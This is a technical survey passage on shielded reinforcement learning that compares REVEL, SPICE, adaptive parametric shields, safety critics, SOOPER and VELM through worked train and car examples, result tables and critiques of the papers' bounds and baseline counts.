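The second and third terms give the distance covered while accelerating for $T$ seconds, and the last gives the distance needed to stop afterwards. With $A = B = T = 1$, $v = 2$ and $e = 10$, the train covers 2.5 while its speed rises to 3, then needs 4.5 to stop. The total is 7, so the train may accelerate only while $x$ is at most 3.

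The invariant is $x + v^2/2B \le e$, which means the train can still stop in time. Braking preserves it, because every metre travelled shortens the stopping distance by a metre. Accelerating preserves it whenever the condition above holds.

At a speed of 2, the train could still stop in time from position 8, but it must brake everywhere beyond position 3, partly because it has only two options. If it could choose any acceleration between −1 and 1, the same calculation would permit up to about 0.37 at position 5.

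The proof holds for all positive values of $A$, $B$ and $T$, so the same proof applies to a train with weaker brakes once the new values are substituted. REVEL's verifier works with particular numbers and has to verify each new program separately.

### When reality departs from the model

Fulton and Platzer add a second monitor, which checks after each step whether the observed change fits the model. If it doesn't, the agent may take any action, because the proof no longer applies. REVEL has no such check, although testing whether the new state lies in $P^\#(s,a)$ would take little computation.

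The method was tested on a simple adaptive cruise control task, using a table-based learning algorithm on a coarse grid of states. After 100,000 training steps, the learned policies were run from 12,848 starting states. The shielded agent never crashed during training or in these runs, but it fell behind the car ahead in 12,375 cases and kept a steady distance in only 473. The unshielded agent crashed in 10,492 cases, fell behind in 2,284 and kept a steady distance in 72.

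The shield prevented crashes, but the agent still drove badly from more than 96% of the starting states. The proof permits a car to drop back forever and leaves following closely to the learning algorithm, which was crude here.

In another test, a disturbance that the model did not include shifted the distance between the cars by 2 units on 5% of steps. Shielded policies crashed from 3 to 7 of the starting states, depending on training length, while unshielded ones crashed from more than 10,500. When the disturbance occurred on half the steps, the shielded policy crashed from 41. Rewarding the agent for returning to situations that fit the model lowered this to 34, which suggests that an inaccurate model can still help guide the agent.

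### The largest safe envelope

Anderson and colleagues object that shields built before training are "one-size-fits-all". The monitor does not adapt to what the agent has learned, so it can restrict exploration unnecessarily.

The car example shows that this depends on the shield. Full braking from any speed up to 1 brings the car to at most 0.91 on the next step, so every speed up to 1 is safe. A fixed shield with full braking as its backup can permit any action that keeps the next speed at or below 1, which means any acceleration up to $9.9 - 10v$. From the first episode, the car may accelerate fully at every speed up to 0.89. REVEL starts with a more conservative program and reaches the same upper limit only after replacing it, perhaps several times. No update could improve on the fixed shield, because every action it blocks could take the car over the limit.

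The argument extends beyond the car. If $\phi$ is an invariant of some program, that program can keep the system safe forever from every state in $\phi$, so $\phi$ lies inside the winning region $W$. A shield built on $W$ therefore permits every action that REVEL's monitor would permit under the same worst-case model, after any number of updates. REVEL's measured gain over its own fixed shield cannot be a gain over this one. (This holds for true invariants, but not always for proofs that cover a limited number of steps.)

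$W$ is also the union of all the invariants that safe policies could have, which suggests that REVEL could be improved by keeping the old invariant when it adopts a new program, instead of discarding it as it does now. If $g_1$ keeps the system in $\phi_1$ and $g_2$ keeps it in $\phi_2$, the monitor can accept any action that is sure to lead into $\phi_1 \cup \phi_2$. The backup is whichever program has an invariant containing the current state. The permitted region would then never shrink. For example, keeping $[-0.1, 0.6]$ alongside $[0, 1]$ would let the car drive fast and still roll back slightly.

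However, $W$ is the largest safe region only for a given model. If the expert has to allow for brakes half as strong as the train's real ones, the train in the example, moving at a speed of 2, needs 11.5 of clear track instead of 7 before it may accelerate. Removing this extra margin requires a better model. A better proof cannot remove it, and neither can REVEL, because it updates its program but never $P^\#$.

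### Ruling out models while acting

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer start with a set of possible models, each with a controller proved safe for that model. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every model in the set. After each step, it removes the models that the observed change contradicts, along with their restrictions. If one of the original models is accurate, the agent never enters an unsafe state.

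Suppose the train's brakes have a strength of either 0.5 or 1. At a speed of 2, it initially needs 11.5 units of clear track to accelerate safely. If braking for one second slows it by 1, that rules out the weaker brakes, and from then on it needs only 7 units at the same speed.

The models come from *verification-preserving model updates*. Each update automatically changes the physical equations, the controller's conditions and the proof together, so the new model also has a valid proof. One update adds a disturbance to the equations. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle and requires the robot to stay clear of the whole circle. A third constructs linear equations, a controller and a proof from recorded data. Designers would normally apply these updates before training because they take a lot of computation.

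The agent can also choose actions to learn which model is accurate. Fulton and Platzer prove that if every state offers a safe action that distinguishes a wrong model from the accurate one, an agent that regularly tries such actions will eventually eliminate the wrong model. Such an action may not exist, because the most informative action may be unsafe under one of the remaining models.

In a cruise control experiment, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed at random between episodes. The new method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method, and it earned more reward.

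The method keeps a list of models and removes one as soon as an observation contradicts it. With a noisy sensor, a single bad reading could remove the accurate model, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Limits that loosen with measurement

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, by Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent, uses bounds on unknown quantities instead of the list of models. The expert proves that the controller is safe for any values of the bounds. During training, measurements tighten the bounds, and the monitor uses the latest values without a new proof.

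For example, suppose the train's computer commands an acceleration $u$, but the train actually accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, with $\theta$ and $\varphi$ unknown. The monitor uses the strongest acceleration and the weakest braking that the bounds allow. The table shows how much clear track a train moving at a speed of 2 needs before it may accelerate fully, with $A$, $B$ and $T$ still equal to 1.

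| Bounds on $\theta$ | Upper bound on $\varphi$ | Strongest acceleration | Weakest full braking | Clear track needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 12.3 |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| exactly 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The expert must also prove that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. New knowledge can therefore only enlarge the permitted region, whereas a REVEL update can remove states from it.

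An unknown quantity, such as the slope of the track, may also vary from place to place. The expert then supplies a limit on how fast it can change. If the slope's effect on acceleration can change by at most 0.01 per metre, and its upper bound at the train's current position is 0.2, the bound 30 metres further on is 0.5 until the train takes a new measurement. REVEL's worst-case model would have to allow for the steepest possible slope everywhere on such a track.

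### A guarantee with a budget

Sensor readings contain random errors, so a bound inferred from them might be wrong. Suppose each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong bound. With a single reading, it must set the bound 0.48 above the measured value, but averaging 25 independent readings reduces this margin to 0.095.

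Every bound the agent infers this way uses up part of a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the user will tolerate. If the budget is $\varepsilon$, the agent stays safe forever with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Once the agent has used up the budget, it can infer no more bounds from noisy readings, but the guarantee still holds.

This guarantee combines two of the senses of "safe" described earlier. The bounds hold with high probability, and while they hold, the agent is safe in the worst case. The calculation assumes that the errors follow the stated distribution, so a sensor that drifted steadily in one direction would invalidate it.

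An agent that measured a slope twenty times and kept only the most favourable result would obtain a bound that was too loose. Feng and colleagues therefore require the agent to choose which readings to combine, and how much of the budget to use, without seeing the measured values. The agent may also use each reading in only one control cycle. Within these rules, a network can learn when a new bound is worth the readings and budget it uses.

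### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks:

- In *Sisyphean Train*, a train carries goods up and down the same hill.
- In *Versatile Train*, a train has to cope with many different tracks. They ran this task with irregular tracks and accurate sensors, and again with smoother tracks and noisier sensors.
- In *Crossing the River*, a robot with a lamp must find a bridge at night.
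- In *Revisiting ACAS X*, an aircraft must avoid an intruder that may or may not be following the same collision-avoidance rules.

The baselines for the adaptive shield were an agent with no shield and an agent with a fixed one. Both agents received the inferred bounds, but the fixed shield did not loosen in response to them. The table gives average returns after training (higher is better) and crashes during training, averaged over three seeds.

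| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Versatile Train, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Versatile Train, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Crossing the River | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Revisiting ACAS X | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

Neither shielded agent crashed. The unshielded agent crashed even after training in every setting except the irregular tracks, averaging 25 crashes in 10,000 steps on the aircraft task.

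The adaptive shield recovered about half of the return lost to the fixed shield on Sisyphean Train and 95% on the aircraft task. On the river task, the fixed shield makes success impossible because the robot may cross only where there is provably a bridge. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until the bridge came into view.

These gains depend on how loose the initial bounds were, just as REVEL's gains depend on how conservative its initial program was. If the fixed shield had started with accurate bounds, the gains would have been much smaller.

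The allowed probability of a crash was 0.001 for the whole of Sisyphean Train and one in ten million per episode on the other tasks. If every episode ran to full length, those tasks had between 4,000 and 10,000 training episodes, so the theorem limits the probability of any crash in a run to between 0.0004 and 0.001. Three runs without a crash are consistent with these limits but too few to confirm them.

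The shields took up between 2.5% and 14.3% of training time, a far smaller share than REVEL's shield updates on most of its tasks.

### When such a proof is practical

The human effort comes before training. The four case studies required 32 proofs, of which KeYmaera X completed 27 automatically or with trivial help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour. The estimate excludes modelling the system and finding the invariant, which is probably harder.

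Finding the invariant is easiest when one simple manoeuvre avoids danger from almost any state. For a train, that manoeuvre is braking, and the expert only has to write down the condition for it to work. Even a complicated system may have a simple shield, because the model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the tank's heater or the passengers' comfort.

A walking robot has no equivalent of braking, and its balance depends on many joints at once. Solving a game doesn't help either, because six variables with 100 values each give a trillion states. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies the reliance on hand-crafted symbolic states as a major drawback of formally constrained methods. A monitor for the train, for example, needs a position and a speed. If the input comes from cameras, another component must extract these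 from the images, and a proof about the controller doesn't cover that component's errors.

Few reinforcement learning researchers use shields, even for finite models. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to poor integration with standard training software and the expertise needed to write a model. Their library, TempestPy, fixes the integration problem and generates models automatically for a family of grid worlds. For other tasks, the user must still supply a model.

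An example from their library also shows why the form of the guarantee matters. It computes the risk of failure within 15 steps and permits actions with a risk of up to 5%. That calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, which it need not do. If it takes a new 5% risk on each of 15 steps, it fails with a probability of 54%.

REVEL requires less insight from the expert, who supplies only a model and one safe program. This helps when nobody can describe the full set of safe actions. But REVEL's verifier works poorly with many variables, and a person is most likely to find that set by hand in small systems. REVEL is therefore most useful for small systems with no obvious safe manoeuvre. Where braking is enough to keep the system safe, REVEL's network could train inside the hand-proved region with braking as its shield, without the projection step.

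## SPICE: shielding with a learned model and weakest preconditions

REVEL updates its program during training but never its worst-case model, which a person has to write beforehand. SPICE (Symbolic Preconditions for Constrained Exploration) learns the model instead. Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on the same ten tasks as REVEL, and the results give some idea of how much learning the model reduces safety.

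### Learning a model and training inside it

SPICE starts with no data, so the agent first runs a random policy without a shield and records what happens. SPICE uses these records to fit a model $M$ that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The network then trains on episodes simulated with $M$, where crashes are harmless. When the agent returns to the real environment, a shield built from $M$ checks its actions, and SPICE uses the new records to improve $M$. In the experiments, the agent ran 10 real episodes for each model update, followed by 70 simulated ones.

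SPICE has no verified program and no invariant. Before every real action, it works out afresh which actions are safe. It first approximates $M$ near the current state and the proposed action by a linear formula,

$$x' = Ax + Bu + c + \Delta,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action, and each component of the unknown error $\Delta$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. For each action, the formula gives a box of possible next states, so it does the job of $P^\#$. Unlike REVEL's model, it is valid only near the current state, and only with high probability.

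### Working backwards from the speed limit

SPICE then computes a *weakest precondition*, a term from program verification for the least restrictive requirement on a program's input that guarantees a given property of its output. If a program adds 1 to $x$ and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is $x > -1$. In SPICE, the "program" is the linear model, its input is a state and an action, and its output must be a safe state.

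Suppose the car is travelling at 0.9 and SPICE looks two steps ahead. The speeds after one and two steps, $v_1$ and $v_2$, must both be at most 1. Working backwards, SPICE replaces $v_2$ with $v_1 + 0.1a_1 + 0.01$, using the worst disturbance, and then replaces $v_1$ in the same way. Only the two actions remain unknown:

$$0.91 + 0.1a_0 \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.92 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 \le 1,$$

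or $a_0 \le 0.9$ and $a_0 + a_1 \le 0.8$.

If the network proposes full acceleration, $a_0 = 1$, SPICE finds the pair of actions that satisfies both conditions and whose first action is closest to 1. Computers can quickly solve this *quadratic program*, a standard problem of minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints. The solution is $a_0 = 0.9$, with a plan to brake by at least 0.1 on the next step.

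The paper gives the answer as 0.8, which is correct only if the next action cannot be negative. It also describes the permitted region as a triangle, which suggests that the example leaves out braking.

The car executes only the first action, and SPICE solves a new problem at the next step. The limit of 0.9 matches the fixed shield's limit with full braking, $9.9 - 10v$. With an accurate model, SPICE therefore gives the network as much freedom at this speed as the best fixed shield, without anyone having to find an invariant.

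### How far to look ahead

Enforcing a speed limit takes little foresight because braking affects speed at once, whereas it affects position only a step later. In Anderson and colleagues' second example, a robot on a plane must keep either $x \ge 2$ or $y \le 1$. At each step, its position changes by 0.1 times its velocity, and its velocity changes by 0.1 times its acceleration.

Suppose the robot is far to the left, so it must keep $y \le 1$. It is at $y = 0.8$, moving upwards at 0.5, and its acceleration can be anything from −1 to 1. A two-step check permits full acceleration, because $y$ will be only 0.91 after two steps. But the robot is then moving too fast, and even full braking from the second step on leaves it at 1.03 after five steps. A five-step check permits an acceleration of up to 0.25, which is still too much, because the robot can stop in time only if its acceleration is 0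 or less.

Looking further ahead isn't always better, because the model's errors add up. If $\varepsilon$ for the car were 0.15 instead of 0.01, each step of full braking would lower the speed by 0.1 but add 0.15 of uncertainty, so the upper limit on the speed would rise by 0.05. Starting from 0.9, that limit would be 1.0 after two steps and 1.05 after three, so a two-step check would find a safe plan but a three-step check would not. When SPICE finds no safe plan, it falls back on a simple controller that is not always safe.

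Anderson and colleagues found in their experiments that looking one step ahead usually gave poor safety, and that a very long horizon also increased violations on several tasks. They used a horizon of five steps throughout.

A safe area made of several regions causes another difficulty. With two regions and five steps, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible sequences of regions. To avoid checking them all, SPICE requires the robot to stay in one region for the whole horizon, which leaves two cases. This rules out some safe plans. For example, the robot could be at (1.95, 0.95) after one step and at (2.05, 1.05) after two. Both positions are safe, but the first satisfies only $y \le 1$ and the second only $x \ge 2$, so SPICE rejects the plan. The robot can still move from one region to the other by first entering the area where both conditions hold.

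### What the theorem promises

The safety theorem assumes that, for every state and action, the real next state differs from the model's prediction by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability below $\delta_M$. It also assumes that the linear formula is a sound approximation of $M$. Under these assumptions, a shielded agent is safe after $i$ steps, within the horizon, with probability at least

$$(1 - \delta_M)^i .$$

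The shield's calculation is correct if every prediction is accurate enough, and this is the probability that $i$ predictions in a row are all accurate enough.

For 95% safety over five steps, $(1 - \delta_M)^5$ must be at least 0.95, so the model can be wrong on at most about 1% of steps ($\delta_M \le 1 - 0.95^{1/5} \approx 0.0102$).

The paper's own formula for the permitted error, with safety level $\delta$ and horizon $H$, is

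$$\delta_M < 1 - \frac{1-\delta}{e^{H-1}}.$$

For the same case, this formula allows a model that is wrong on 98% of steps, for which the theorem's lower bound on the probability of safety is less than two in a billion. It also allows more model error as the horizon gets longer. The formula is right only for a horizon of one step, and the correct version is $1 - (1-\delta)^{1/H}$. This mistake does not affect the theorem itself.

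An error rate of 1% is too high for a whole episode. Over 100 steps, the same calculation gives only a 36% chance that every prediction holds. Raising that chance to 95% would require an error rate of about one in 2,000.

The paper's main text requires only that the first state be safe. The appendix adds the necessary condition that the shield can find a safe plan at every step. For example, the robot at $y = 0.85$ with an upward speed of 0.6 is in a safe state, but no plan can keep it safe.

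The assumption about the model is harder to justify because it covers every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. If the car has only driven below 0.3, its data may be little help in predicting how it responds at 0.9.

### Learned safety critics

SPICE's closest competitor in the experiments was a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to eventually lead to failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains one to overestimate this risk. An extra term in the training loss raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. This makes unfamiliar actions look more dangerous than the data alone would suggest.

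The agent samples an action from its policy and carries it out only if the critic's risk estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times. If no sample passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method needs only a signal that a failure has occurred, not a model of the environment. The agent must fail a few times to learn what failure is, so they accept that zero failures is impossible. Their method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods in five simulated tasks, which included pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs. Quite a few failures still occurred early in training, while the critic was inaccurate, even with the permitted failure probability set to zero.

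They also prove an upper bound on each new policy's probability of failure:

$$\chi + \text{sampling error} - \frac{\Delta_C}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted probability, $\Delta_C$ is the critic's average overestimate, and $\kappa$ limits how far one update can move the policy. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk that letting the new policy choose one action causes in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both $\kappa$ and $\epsilon_C$ equal to 0.01, the last term is 14. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is then uninformative unless the critic overestimates enough to cancel that term.

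SPICE should need less data and fewer failures than methods that learn a critic, because every recorded step improves its one-step model, whether or not it leads to a failure. For example, the model can learn how acceleration changes a car's speed from data collected while driving slowly. A critic has to connect actions with failures that may come much later.

### Violations on the ten tasks

Anderson and colleagues could not obtain the critic's code, so they wrote their own version inside SPICE, changing only the shield. They stopped each training run after 48 hours. The table shows the violations during training, with CPO's counts from the REVEL paper in the second column for comparison.

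| Task | CPO, REVEL paper | CPO, SPICE paper | Safety critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acc | 673 | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| car-racing | 22.4 | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| mountain-car | 3.6 | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| noisy-road | 8,526.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noisy-road-2d | 0 | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| obstacle | 1.0 | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| obstacle2 | 118.6 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| pendulum | 9,906 | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
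| road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| road-2d | 70.8 | 103 | 64 | 41 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE reduced violations by 89% on average compared with CPO and by 73% compared with the critic. But it had more violations than the critic on acc, car-racing and obstacle2. They suggest this is because the linear approximation can be inaccurate and because a critic can predict dangers more than five steps away.

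The averages depend heavily on two tasks, mountain-car and obstacle, where the critic had 398 and 62 times as many violations as SPICE. Without those two tasks, SPICE's average reduction in violations falls from 73% to 8% compared with the critic, and from 89% to 64% compared with CPO. The averages are geometric means of the ratios between the methods' violation counts, and they exclude the two tasks on which no method had a violation. Adding up the violations on all ten tasks instead gives reductions of 44% compared with the critic and 66% compared with CPO.

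SPICE performed close to CPO on most tasks and about the same as the critic. But it had more than a thousand safety violations on each of three tasks, while REVEL's goal is to have none, so a hand-written model is worth using where someone can write an accurate one.

### Why the baseline counts disagree

The SPICE and REVEL papers' counts for CPO agree closely on acc and road, and roughly on road-2d. On the other seven tasks, the counts differ by a factor of at least five, or only one of them is zero. On mountain-car and obstacle, the SPICE paper's count is more than 600 times the REVEL paper's.

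These gaps are far larger than SPICE's average advantage over CPO, a factor of 9.5, and can even reverse the comparison. Compared with the CPO counts reported in the REVEL paper, SPICE had more violations on five tasks, fewer on four and the same number on one.

The CPO implementation is one possible cause. The REVEL experiments used a version from a safety benchmark, with a stricter limit on violations than its default, while the SPICE experiments used the original code. The runs may also differ in length, since the REVEL runs had a fixed number of steps and the SPICE runs had a time limit. Neither table divides its totals by the number of steps. Banerjee and colleagues ran CPO and two other unshielded algorithms on five of the tasks and found that all three mostly avoided violations.

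The total number of violations also depends on how they are counted. A car that breaks the limit adds one if the episode ends at the first violation, but it can add dozens if the episode continues and every step over the limit counts.

The comparison between SPICE and the critic is more informative because the two share code, a learned model and a training algorithm. But it uses Anderson and colleagues' version of the critic, which may not match the original.

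Ambadkar and colleagues later ran SPICE while testing its successor, RAMPS. On their pendulum task, where every episode ended at the first violation, SPICE had 495 violations and RAMPS had between 25 and 69, depending on the version. SPICE failed on all four of their walking and running tasks, in which the largest robot had 348 state variables, while RAMPS could train on all four.

RAMPS uses one linear model for the whole state space, sometimes after converting the state into a larger set of learned features. It chooses the longest horizon for which a safe plan exists, up to five steps, and adds a safety margin that grows with the accumulated error. When Ambadkar and colleagues removed this margin, violations continued throughout training.

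If a safe plan exists at every step, the RAMPS theorem guarantees safety for $K$ steps with probability at least $1 - K\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that one prediction error exceeds the assumed bound. The paper recommends setting this bound at the 99th percentile of measured errors. With that setting, $\delta$ cannot fall below 0.01 however much data is collected, so the guaranteed probability reaches zero by step 100. The evidence that RAMPS is safe over longer runs comes from the experiments.

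### The unprotected first policy

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that SPICE's random first policy has no protection, and suggest starting with a cautious model that improves over time. RAMPS doesn't require a safe first policy either. Protection that starts with the second policy may come too late for a robot that one fall could destroy.

Vignola and colleagues argue that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nothing can then certify a policy as safe. That knowledge need not be a model written from physics.

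*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which starts from a cautious *prior policy* trained in an imperfect simulator or on existing data. SOOPER gives each episode a cost budget $d$. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. If the total is below $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over.

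Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has used 4 (ignoring discounting). An action passes if its estimated future cost is 5, but not if it is 7. The estimate comes from a learned model, usually a group of neural networks. Where their predictions disagree, SOOPER adds a penalty to the expected cost, so the agent is more cautious in unfamiliar situations.

The learning network trains in simulation. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior policy would have taken over, and the network then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. The network therefore learns to avoid interventions when it can safely earn more on its own. A bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain helps the agent collect the data it needs to rely less on the prior policy.

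Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy from the first episode on keeps its expected cost within the budget. This bound on the average is weaker than REVEL's guarantee and doesn't rule out particular unsafe states.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the prior policy. The policy must meet the budget under every model considered plausible at the start, and its expected cost from *every* state must be no higher than that of the best policy that keeps to the budget. A prior policy trained to drive slowly, for example, would have to recover well from speeds it would never reach by itself.

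Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the prior policy had trained under different dynamics. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five. On each task, it performed at least as well as every other method that stayed within the budget. It also stayed within its budget when controlling a pole on a cart from camera images and when starting from a policy trained on 2 million recorded steps.

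They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a policy developed in a simulator. Over five runs, the car's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and its final reward was about twice that of the prior policy. REVEL and SPICE have no comparable test on hardware. None of these experiments used REVEL's tasks, so they don't show which method would be safer on those tasks.

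Vignola and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SOOPER, criticize such methods as too cautious and reliant on carefully tuned exploration bonuses. Their alternative draws multiple possible models from the data and requires each policy to meet the budget in all of them. Their proof requires exponentially more models as the number of state variables grows, but they find that far fewer are enough in practice.

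The quality of the starting policy can matter more than the learning algorithm. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), one pretrained safety policy led to no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst led to more than 25. On a cart-pole task, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the system had detected the danger but switched too late.

Goodall requires a backup controller and an invariant for it at the start, which is more than a good initial policy. The agent starts inside the invariant and may leave it if a learned model predicts, with high probability, that the controller could bring it back within a fixed number of steps without entering an unsafe state. This protects the first policy and lets the agent explore beyond the invariant. But someone must establish that the invariant holds on the real system, which requires much of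 the knowledge that learning a model was supposed to replace.

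## VELM: verifying the whole task on a learned formula

REVEL verifies its program on a model that must be written by hand, while SPICE learns its model but checks only the next five steps. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) presents VELM, which applies REVEL's projection in an unknown environment. VELM learns the model as a formula instead of a neural network because a verifier can analyze a formula over a whole episode.

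### One round of training

VELM begins without data, so a network with random weights first acts in the real environment with no shield. Each round then has four steps:

1. Fit a formula to the recorded data and add an error band wide enough to cover every recorded step.
2. Train the network on episodes simulated with the formula.
3. Fit a simpler controller to the network, and prove on the formula that this controller is safe for the whole episode.
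4. Run the network in the real environment with the controller as its shield, and record what happens.

REVEL's network learns only inside the current invariant. VELM's network trains in simulation without a shield, so it can find a faster route that the current shield would block, and the next controller will imitate that route. A single round can therefore move the permitted region to states the agent has never visited, where the proof holds only if the learned formula is accurate.

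### A formula for a pole on a cart

*Symbolic regression* searches for the form of a formula as well as the numbers in it. VELM uses the program Operon, which recombines and alters a population of candidate formulas and keeps those that fit best. The candidates can contain the four arithmetic operations, sines, cosines, constants and the task's variables.

In the CartPole task, a cart moves left and right to balance a hinged pole. The state consists of the cart's position $x$ and speed $\dot x$ and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\dot\theta$. For a control action $u$, VELM learned these next values:

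$$\begin{aligned}
x' &= x + 0.02\,\dot x, \qquad \theta' = \theta + 0.02\,\dot\theta,\\
\dot x' &= \dot x + 0.019u - (0.001u\sin(0.999\theta) + 0.001)\sin\theta - 0.007\sin 2\theta,\\
\dot\theta' &= \dot\theta - \big(0.029u + (0.001\dot x + 0.002\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\dot\theta - 0.02)\sin\theta\big)\cos\theta\\
&\quad + 0.3\cos(\theta - 1.58).
\end{aligned}$$

Much of this is recognizable physics. The last term is almost $0.3\sin\theta$, the pull of gravity on a leaning pole, and would equal it if 1.58 were $\pi/2$ (about 1.571). Because of the difference, the formula predicts that a motionless, upright pole with no force on the cart will start to turn, gaining about 0.003 of angular velocity per step. That must be wrong, since nothing pushes the pole to either side.

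The error band is meant to absorb such mistakes. If $f$ is the formula, VELM's model is

$$F(s,a) = f(s,a) + [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the recorded data. The simulator adds a random error from this band at each step. The verifier has to allow for every error in it, so $F$ does the job of REVEL's $P^\#$.

### Why a verifier can follow a formula

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how verifiers commonly track a system that contains a neural network by computing a new box, or another simple shape, at every step. Each new shape adds some error.

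Suppose each step turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin, roughly as a frictionless pendulum does in suitable units. After eight steps, every state is back where it started. But after each turn the verifier has to enclose the tilted box in an upright one, which makes the box $\sqrt2$ times wider. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*, and after eight steps it leaves the box 16 times too wide.

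A *Taylor model* avoids it by recording how the current state depends on the initial one. It consists of a polynomial in the initial state and a *remainder*, an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. In the pendulum example, the polynomials after eight steps are the initial coordinates again, and the bounds have not grown. A *flowpipe* is a series of Taylor models that covers the system's motion over time.

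Zonotopes would also handle a pure rotation exactly, but polynomials can follow curves too. In *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan give an example that combines an exponential with a sine, where raising the polynomial's degree from three to four shrinks the remainder from ±1 to ±0.1.

CartPole's formula suits this method. For angles up to 0.2 radians, $\theta - \theta^3/6$ differs from $\sin\theta$ by less than three millionths. A relu neuron is much harder to approximate because its output has a corner. For inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, the best straight line is off by up to 0.05, and raising the polynomial's degree reduces this error only slowly. A network model contains many such neurons, and their errors pass through its later layers and into the next time step.

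*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) warns that remainders can grow even with a formula. In the example of the car with $a = -v$, the disturbance contributes ±0.01 to the speed after one step. Braking should shrink this contribution to ±0.009 on the next step, but basic Taylor model arithmetic treats the remainders of the speed and the action as unrelated, so it adds them and gets ±0.011. A long task is therefore verifiable only if $\varepsilon$ is small or the tool uses a better method for handling remainders.

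Enclosing the behaviour of a system with a known formula can be quick. The tool in *TERA* (Iraky and Sogokon, 2026) took 13 seconds to do this for a seven-variable biochemical network, which appears to be the system behind one of VELM's test tasks. Learned neural networks are also becoming easier to analyse in this way. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) combines Taylor models with network bounds that preserve linear dependencies between variables, and trains the networks to be easier to verify. If that approach scales, VELM's choice of formulas over neural networks may matter less.

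### One linear rule per time step

The neural controller causes the same difficulty as a neural model, so VELM replaces it with a *time-varying linear controller*,

$$g(s,t) = K_t\, s + b_t,$$

which has a separate linear rule for each time step. For CartPole, each rule needs four weights and a constant. The car's controller could accelerate fully for eight steps and then use $a = 0.9 - v$.

VELM fits this controller by minimizing the average difference between its actions and the network's, plus a penalty $\lambda L$. $L$ is the size of the worst safety violation anywhere in the computed flowpipe, or zero if all its states are safe. For example, if the flowpipe reaches a speed of 1.04, $L$ is 0.04. VELM keeps raising $\lambda$ while $L$ is positive, which gives safety increasing weight.

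The verifier provides no gradient for $L$, so VELM estimates one by nudging all the controller's parameters in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and verifying both versions. The approach comes from Wang and Zhu's earlier *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (2023).

REVEL proves a box of rules safe before every step of its fit. VELM's fit may pass through unsafe controllers, which do no harm because they run only on the model. This could help VELM move from one safe route around an obstacle to another, a change REVEL could not make. VELM accepts a controller only when $L$ is exactly zero, but the published algorithm never stops if it can't find one. REVEL can always keep its old program, but VELM's old controller has a proof only for the old formula.

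### Using the flowpipe as a shield

Let $S_i$ be the set of states that the controller can reach after $i$ steps. If the car's starting speed is between 0 and 0.1, the controller above gives

$$S_0 = [0, 0.1],\quad S_1 = [0.09, 0.21],\quad S_2 = [0.18, 0.32],$$

and so on. At step $t$, the shield accepts the network's action if all the possible next states lie in a single $S_i$ with $i \le t+1$. Suppose the car's speed is 0.15 at step 1. Full acceleration leads to between 0.24 and 0.26, inside $S_2$, and full braking leads to between 0.04 and 0.06, inside $S_0$. The shield accepts both.

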